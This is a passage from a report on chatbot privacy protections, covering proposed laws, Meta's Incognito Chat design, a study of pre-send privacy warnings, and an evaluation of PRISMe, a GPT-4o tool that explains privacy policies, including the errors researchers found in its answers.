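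| Proposal | Status | What users would learn about their data | Limits on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Chatbot Protection Act | Introduced in the Senate in July | When people may review chats; that no professional privilege protects certain chats | Consent for training |
| People-First Chatbot Act | Introduced in the House in July | What they are consenting to | Consent for training; no ads based on chats; five-year storage limit |
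| Youth AI Privacy Act | Advanced by a Senate committee by August | Nothing in its main disclosure, which is about AI | Limits on personalizing answers with children's data |
| New Jersey A5607 | Advanced by an Assembly committee in October | Not a label; based on the model bill | Limits on training, targeted ads and profiling |
| Singapore's info card | Published in July; voluntary | Suggested points on collection, storage, sharing and training | None |

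### Sealed Mode

In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis argues that warning labels alone cannot close the gap, because the chatbot's friendly, fluent design keeps encouraging people to confide in it. Christakis proposes limits that companies would build into the product. One is "Sealed Mode", a clearly marked part of a chatbot for sensitive subjects such as health. The company would not train on these conversations or use them for advertising. It would delete them quickly and let staff read them only in defined exceptional cases. The chatbot could still remember earlier sealed conversations, but this memory would stay separate from the rest of the service.

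A version of this now exists. On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat for its AI on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, explain how it works:

1. The user's phone asks Meta's server to prove which software it is running, and refuses to send anything if this does not match the version that Meta has publicly logged.
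2. The phone encrypts the message and sends it through another company, which can see who the user is but not what they wrote.
3. The message reaches a sealed area of Meta's server, where the hardware is designed to stop even Meta's administrators from reading it.
4. The AI writes its answer there, and the server encrypts the answer and erases the conversation from its memory.

Meta's system makes users less dependent on the company's word about what happens on its servers, which a label cannot do. Two security firms examined the system. One found 28 problems, eight of them serious, and Meta fixed all eight before launch. The design still depends on the hardware being secure, and researchers have broken into similar hardware.

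Users give up some convenience for this protection. Incognito Chat handles only text and forgets the conversation when the user leaves. Meta can't read the chats to investigate abuse, although automatic safety checks still run inside the sealed area. These limits are reasonable for someone asking about a rash, but fewer people would accept them for a long work project.

Simpler practices would also make a label easier to write. Christakis recommends that companies stop tying storage periods to the training choice and stop letting a thumbs-up override a user's refusal of training. If the imaginary chatbot in the earlier storage table followed both recommendations, the table would shrink from five rows to three: ordinary deletion, flagged chats and court orders. But a company that offered a sealed mode would need to explain that its other chats lack this protection. As drafted, the People-First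 Chatbot Act would also bar companies from describing any chat as confidential, with no exception for a sealed mode.

### Warnings while people type

A fixed label cannot respond to what someone is about to send. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested a panel that opens before a message is sent. Ten computer science students used an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarizing emails and searching a rental contract, without knowing that the study was about privacy. In a second session, one to four days later, the panel opened whenever they tried to send names, addresses, social security numbers or certain other details. It offered to remove, replace or blur them, and included shortcuts to the training and memory settings.

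Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none opened the privacy settings. With it, eight removed or disguised at least some of the details it flagged, and five changed at least one of the two settings. The difference is large, but the study was small. Every student used the panel in the second session, so practice could explain some of the difference, and the details belonged to invented people.

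The panel didn't flag all sensitive information, and a compulsory version wouldn't either. The researchers deliberately left some unflagged, such as bank account and insurance numbers. Four students noticed such details, or realized there might be some, but did nothing about them. Only one went looking for them. People may therefore treat a message without a warning as safe.

One student first said they would opt out of training, then read a description of the setting that matched ChatGPT's own and decided to let training continue. The wording of a company's explanation can influence the choice as much as the switch does, so a regulator might need to test both. Another student opted out of training, turned off memory and then stopped disguising personal details because they trusted the company's promise. A line on a label would have made clear that staff could still read those details for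 safety reasons.

A panel and a label therefore serve different purposes. The panel can prevent someone from sending a social security number, but it cannot help them choose a chatbot or show them how long the company will keep the message.

### Asking an AI to explain the policy

AI could make a label unnecessary if it answered each person's questions about the full policy. *You don’t need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) presents PRISMe, a browser add-on built to do this. The add-on sends a website's privacy policy to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and shows a green, yellow or red smiley. Users can open a list of scores or ask the model questions, and choose how long and how technical the answers are.

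The 22 people who tried it in Germany liked it, and all agreed that the simpler language improved their understanding. But the researchers left comprehension tests to future work, so the participants' impression could be wrong, as with layered notices.

The researchers also checked the model's 368 answers and found problems in 60 of them, or 16%. In 12 cases, the model repeated a company's flattering language, and in another 12 it left out relevant information. Thirteen answers were incomplete because the add-on had collected only part of the policy. The model made up information in five answers, and in one case this led it to recommend a service with worse privacy. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones would probably do better on all of these problems except the missing policy text.

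PRISMe also chose its own criteria for each website, so its scores were hard to compare. *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (2025), by the same team, reports that some participants wanted to see the passages behind a rating. People with little prior knowledge relied on the tool most, and they are the least likely to notice a mistake. *Privy* (2026) describes a similar add-on that also finds people's privacy rights in a policy and guides them through the screens where they can exercise those rights.

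Even with better models, all these tools can only explain what companies have published. Liu and colleagues found that those documents were often vague or incomplete. An AI that reads "we may retain some data as necessary" cannot work out how many days that means. A compulsory label would make the company state the number. If the regulator also required a machine-readable version, as the GDPR does for electronic icons, an AI assistant could apply the label to the user's own settings.
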